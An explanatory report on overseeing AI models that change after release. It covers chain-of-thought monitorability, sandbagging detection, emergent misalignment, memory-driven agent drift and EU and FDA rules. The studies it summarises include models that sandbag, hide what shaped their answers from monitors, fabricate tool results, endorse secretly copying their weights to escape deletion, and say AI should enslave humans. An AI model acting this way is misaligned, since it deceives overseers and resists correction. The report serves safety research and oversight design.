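Larger models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation per token and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained models whose pre-training computation differed by up to a factor of 100 and compared them at equal ability. A small model at high reasoning effort could roughly match the ability of a large model at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to use the small model this way a "monitorability tax".

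For example, suppose a large model solves 70% of a company's tasks at 2 cents each, with a monitorability score of 0.6. A smaller model that reasons for longer solves 69% at 5 cents each and scores 0.8. With these invented numbers, the company would pay 3 cents more per task and lose one percentage point of accuracy to get a model that is easier to oversee. Customers might also have to wait longer, which OpenAI's comparison didn't include. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance.

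OpenAI also tried questioning models after they had answered, with prompts such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped the monitor most when the original reasoning was short. The models' reasoning about the question gave the monitor more information than their replies to the user did. A company could ask such questions only in suspicious cases, to avoid paying for long reasoning every time.

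### Newer models and a corrected measurement

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets and promised to include monitorability results in the system cards, or safety reports, that it publishes with future frontier reasoning models. It also added results to the existing cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) plots GPT-5.4's monitorability scores against the length of its chain of thought at several effort levels. The plot gives readers a curve for monitorability, much as AISI recommends for capability.

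Guan and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the intervention tests, which run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The original method kept every problem where the behaviour was more common with the change, even if the difference was due to chance. For example, if a hint has no effect and a model makes a certain mistake half the time either way, the difference between the two sets of runs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the hint will often seem to have an effect. A monitor's score then falls unfairly because it can't find evidence of an influence that didn't exist.

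The new method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each set to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. This changed one worrying result, an apparent decline in monitors' ability to detect sandbagging (a model deliberately performing badly) late in a reinforcement learning run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, leaving too few real cases to measure. OpenAI's earlier analysis of two large training runs had found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning, though the effect of much larger runs remained an open question.

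Other developers have begun to use the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares models at similar output lengths because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. On a test of deference, Beam scored about 0.90, while the comparison scores were 0.5 to 0.6. On the process tests, it did about as well as GLM-5.3-Flash, another current model. The large gap on deference shows that some models reveal much more than others in outputs of similar length.

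Comparing models at equal lengths is a fair way to judge how informative their reasoning is, but customers may not run them at equal lengths. Developers have good reason to train models to reason briefly, because shorter reasoning makes answers cheaper and faster. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could reduce monitorability. If a new model reaches the same accuracy as an older one with a third of the tokens, it may be harder to oversee in practice, even if each sentence is just as clear.

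A chain of thought also may not reflect what produced the answer. The model may leave out something that influenced it, or write a plausible argument for a conclusion it would have reached anyway. Guan and colleagues point out that some omissions are harmless. A model doing long multiplication can skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the work. But if a model chose an answer because the user seemed to want it and didn't write that down, the monitor may find only a sensible argument. A longer argument could be more convincing without being more accurate.

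## Oversight of a model that keeps changing

A safety test's results apply to one set of weights, however many tokens the test allows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current oversight depends on developers freezing a model before testing it, so that evaluators examine the same weights customers will use. If the weights keep changing after release, the test report gradually becomes a less accurate description of the product.

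The Initiative's example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions, and these updates can change its safety behavior even if nobody attacks the system. Legitimate discussions with security researchers make it better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so training on their satisfaction makes refusals rarer. CodeBot may also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a formal safety test.

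The Initiative thinks continual learning in frontier models is still some way off. Composer falls between the Initiative's two cases, because Cursor can release a new version every five hours, but each version is a frozen checkpoint that has passed some tests. It is difficult to fit adequate tests into five hours. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns more broadly that when models learn after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

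### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a new software library could also change its answers on unrelated subjects, so evaluators can't retest only its answers about the library and rely on old results for everything else. The strongest evidence that narrow training can have such broad effects comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment pointed it out. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone who was tired of their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned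 answers to these questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, it gave them about 50% of the time.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and the researchers suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

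A standard set of test questions could miss this misalignment. Misaligned answers were more common when the question looked like the training data, for example when the model had to format its answer as Python code, and some models misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. Stopping the training early isn't a simple remedy, because in a Qwen model the training affected performance on the coding task before misalignment became measurable.

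A company would try to keep data this bad out of its updates, so the experiment shows how far an effect can spread rather than how often it happens. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, tested a milder case by training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a research consortium that concludes in 2027 that frontier language models are moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user because it had not been paid for degrading work. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%. Putting the invented finding in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect.

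An auditor model then held five long conversations with the trained model in each of seven scenarios. In conversations about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, though the invented finding covered only 11 specific models. It also endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where the model could use an executive's affair to prevent its own shutdown, it behaved much like the original model. In the remaining scenario, it made up the results of tool calls, which obscured any effect of the new belief. These small samples suggest that a new belief can change a model's behavior a lot in one setting and hardly at all in another, so an evaluator has to guess which settings to test.

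A developer may be able to predict some of these side effects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* used 1,320 unusual texts to study how models apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability a model assigned to a text's key words before training predicted how strongly the new fact would affect its answers in unrelated contexts afterwards. Measuring this probability could help a developer decide which new material calls for the most careful retesting of the model.

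### Safety behaviour over successive updates

Ordinary training data also changes safety behaviour. Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four models with up to 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They tracked 15 aspects of the models' behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery and acceptance of shutdown. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with GRPO moved them by 1.53. After fine-tuning, 28 scores improved and 30 got worse, so averaging the scores would have hidden most of the movement. The largest drop was 26 points.

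The aspects also changed at different times. One model's ability to follow detailed instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the last. Flattery got worse early in some runs and then partly subsided. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model cut the average shift on a more detailed set of scores from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but also reduced some of the improvements.

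In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found far larger losses when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on medicine, law and programming in turn. The safety score in the table combines truthfulness, lack of bias and refusal of harmful requests.

| Method | Safety | New subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
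| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

With ordinary LoRA training, the model lost more than half of its safety score but only 1.3 points on general knowledge. A company that tested only general knowledge for forgetting would have seen almost no change. SafeAnchor limits changes along the weight directions that matter most for safe answers, and retrains on safety examples if a test after an update shows a large enough drop. The test prompts come from a benchmark that also makes up part of the final score, so SafeAnchor may protect other kinds of safe behaviour less well. The two studies used different models, tests and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger loss comes from updating three times in a row.

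Safety can also get worse from one major version to the next, even when the developer has had months to test the new one. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that harmful prompts succeeded 8% more often with newer GPT models and 10% more often with newer Claude models, though Claude remained the safest family. Success fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen.

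### Retesting, limits, logs and rollback

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour throughout its use instead of approving it once. SafeAnchor's test is small enough to repeat easily. It uses 200 harmful prompts, takes about five minutes, and raises an alarm if the refusal rate drops by more than 5% of its original value. For a model that originally refused 90% of the prompts, the alarm would go off below 85.5%.

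A five-hour cycle produces 1,752 versions a year, and testing that many can produce false alarms by chance. Even if the model never changed, its score on 200 fresh prompts would fall below the 85.5% limit about 1.7% of the time, or roughly once every 12 days. If each update lowered the true refusal rate by 0.1 points, comparing each version with the previous one would show almost nothing, while comparing it with the original would show the rate reaching the limit after 45 updates, or a little over nine days.

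Detecting changes in rare behaviour requires much larger tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate rising from 0.4% to 0.9%. In 1,000 answers from each version, the number of bad answers would rise from four to nine, which could easily be chance. A difference of this size becomes statistically significant at about 2,000 answers from each version, and even then it may not be clear whether it matters. The researchers therefore created drift of known strength by training models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. An evaluator can compare a new measurement with these known cases.

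Thorough tests of dangerous abilities are too expensive to run this often. At the prices used earlier, running AISI's 71 cybersecurity tasks could cost up to $35,500 per model, or about $62 million a year if repeated after every update. A company could run small tests on every version and the full set once a week, but users would spend up to a week with versions that had passed only the small tests. The company would also have to keep test conversations out of the training data, or the model might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

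The Initiative also proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs retesting. This requires a way to measure drift. In the experiments described earlier, KL divergence predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight changes did, but it measures changes in the model's outputs only on the prompts used to compute it.

Update logs are more practical. Cursor sends out updates as compressed differences between versions. If a company stored only those differences, a year of updates to Composer 2, at one every five hours, would fit in several terabytes. The log would also have to record which data went into each update and which version answered each user, which could mean keeping private conversations for a long time. The company could also use the log to flag risky data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based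 Sample Selection* that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety. Leaving them out preserved more of the safe behaviour while keeping performance on the new tasks competitive.

The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that encode safe behaviour from the parts that learn. The SafeAnchor results show that this is hard. O-LoRA gave each subject its own directions in the weights and still lost almost half of the safety score. A related idea is to check the internal mechanisms behind refusals after each update. Elcock and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that changes in a model's internal representations correlated closely with changes in behaviour, at up to 0.95. The representations also kept moving away from the original when behaviour partly recovered, so such a check might reveal drift that a behavioural test misses.

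OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a remedy that is not on the Initiative's list. Rollback is harder to use against a fault that has built up over many updates, as the comparison with Composer showed, and it discards everything useful the model has learned since the restored version. It also can't undo code that an agent has already written or advice that someone has already followed.

### Agents that change through their memories

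These measures all monitor the weights, but an agent's behaviour can drift while its weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models store lessons from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and then tested whether the agents would carry out harmful requests. With a fixed set of stored lessons, all seven models complied more often than before on all three benchmarks.

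The researchers also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain this by replacing the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. They got these results on a test of harmful browser tasks with agents that kept adding to their memories.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed without memories | With memories | With a longer prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
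| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore seems to cause most of the rise. Memories of completed tasks describe how to get things done but contain little about when to refuse. Retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe, although each one was harmless. In some cases, though, the memory only helped the model format a command correctly, so it could carry out a harmful request that it had already tried and failed to complete. That is still a risk, but it comes from greater competence rather than greater willingness. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

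The effect can be larger for some agents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that one coding agent's refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% after it built up memories, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with memories meant to represent earlier drift, and attacks succeeded substantially less often when the researchers removed those memories.

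Memories are easier to inspect and delete than changes to weights. But they also affect an agent's behaviour, so an evaluator who tests a newly installed agent and a year later confirms only that its weights are identical has not tested the agent now in use. To reproduce the agent's behaviour at a given time, the evaluator would also need a copy of its memories from that time and the software that selects them.

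### What the law counts as a new system

The EU's AI Act has special rules for systems that continue to learn in high-risk uses, such as hiring software and many medical devices. A provider must assess such a system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it when the system was first assessed and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

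These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Suppose a hiring tool retrains every five hours. If its provider described in advance what data the tool will train on, which scores may change and by how much, most updates would need no new assessment. But the provider can list only the changes it foresees. If training on recruiters' choices also made the tool less truthful, that unlisted change could count as a substantial modification, and the provider would have to detect it before acting on it.

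A coding assistant such as Composer would not normally count as high-risk. The rules on general-purpose models matter more here. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them from August 2026. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model's life cycle, so updating a model every five hours does not create a new model each time, but the provider's duties continue. For models with systemic risk, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, a period in which a model updated every five hours would go through about 876 versions.

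A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, the limit would be about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training if each token takes the same amount of computation. But the amount of computation is a weak guide to how much behaviour has changed. Juggins used about 23 million tokens, roughly 145,000 times fewer, and still changed how a model answered questions about AI welfare. If a company trained on 2 billion tokens every five hours, its total would pass the limit in a little under a year, but the test refers to a single modification, so it is unclear whether a regulator would add the updates together.

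The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed system for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without submitting a new application. The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, and an update that fails the planned tests should not be released.

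A tool that looks for fractures in X-rays could in principle update every five hours under such a plan, because it has one task and doctors can check its answers against known cases. The maker would need a steady supply of new test cases, since making 1,752 update decisions a year with the same X-rays would gradually favour versions that happen to do well on those images. A general assistant is much harder to cover, because nobody can list all its uses or set a pass mark for each, and the plan would not include changes such as emergent misalignment.

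### Amodei's suggestion to forgo continual learning

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that one way to make AI safe could be not to use continual learning, which he said would bring new alignment problems and might not be necessary. He suggested that an international agreement might cover this, but was sceptical that countries would agree to it.

When millions of copies of a model share the same fixed weights, evaluators can learn something about all of them by testing one. If each copy learned separately, one could develop a fault that never appears in the copy evaluators tested. Fixed weights would also let an inspector check fairly simply that the model in use is the one that was tested, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

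The commercial objection is that customers want models that remember their corrections, so if only one company gave up continual learning, it could lose customers to the others. In an interview with Patel the same month, Amodei said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He also described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a company can accept some delay for safety. Giving up a useful ability indefinitely would cost a company much more, unless its competitors did the same.

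How much would be lost by forgoing weight updates after deployment depends on how useful continual learning is. Amodei told Patel that existing training and long context would provide most of the benefit, since a million tokens can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. If Amodei is right, the loss would be relatively small. Patel disagrees, arguing that the skill a human editor has after six months on the job is hard to put into a prompt.

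But if context can replace most of continual learning, it can also bring back part of the risk. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had fixed weights and still became less safe, and in Juggins' questions about the stolen bitcoin, a prompt changed the answers more than training did. A ban on weight updates would therefore make a model easier to inspect and restore, but would not keep its behaviour constant. An agreement would also have to define continual learning, because Cursor's five-hour releases and an ordinary yearly release are both trained on past use and differ mainly in how much time they leave for testing.

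### Learning without changing the released file

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) try to let a model learn while keeping the fixed reference. Developers often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values to save memory. If the neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a weight stored as 0.4 stands for anything between 0.3 and 0.5. If training moves that weight to 0.46, rounding turns it back into 0.4, so the released file doesn't change.

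The method stores the difference of 0.06 in a separate update file. During training, it sets each weight to

released value + M × tanh(z)

where M is the largest shift allowed and training adjusts z. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a weight with a released value of 0.4 and an M of 0.1 can never leave its interval. An operator can remove everything the model has learned by subtracting the update.

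On published Qwen and Gemma models, this method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into the weights. Successive updates still caused forgetting. After five later updates, the model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task, or 84.8% when the researchers replayed some of the old material. The intervals also fill up. The operator can make room by rounding the updated weights to new values, but this creates a new file. In the experiments, the rounding changed 1.1% to 34.6% of the stored values.

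The unchanged file makes it easy to prove which model a company originally tested and to return to it. But users get answers from a different model, the file plus the update, and Liu and colleagues say the original validation does not carry over to it. Over one full series of updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points. In another experiment, the researchers forced the weights back into their intervals after an update had already gone wrong. Every weight then rounded to its released value, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with below 30 for the original model.

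An inspector who compared only the released files could not tell that broken model from the one that passed its tests. The inspector would also need the update file, and would have to run new tests on the released files and the update together.
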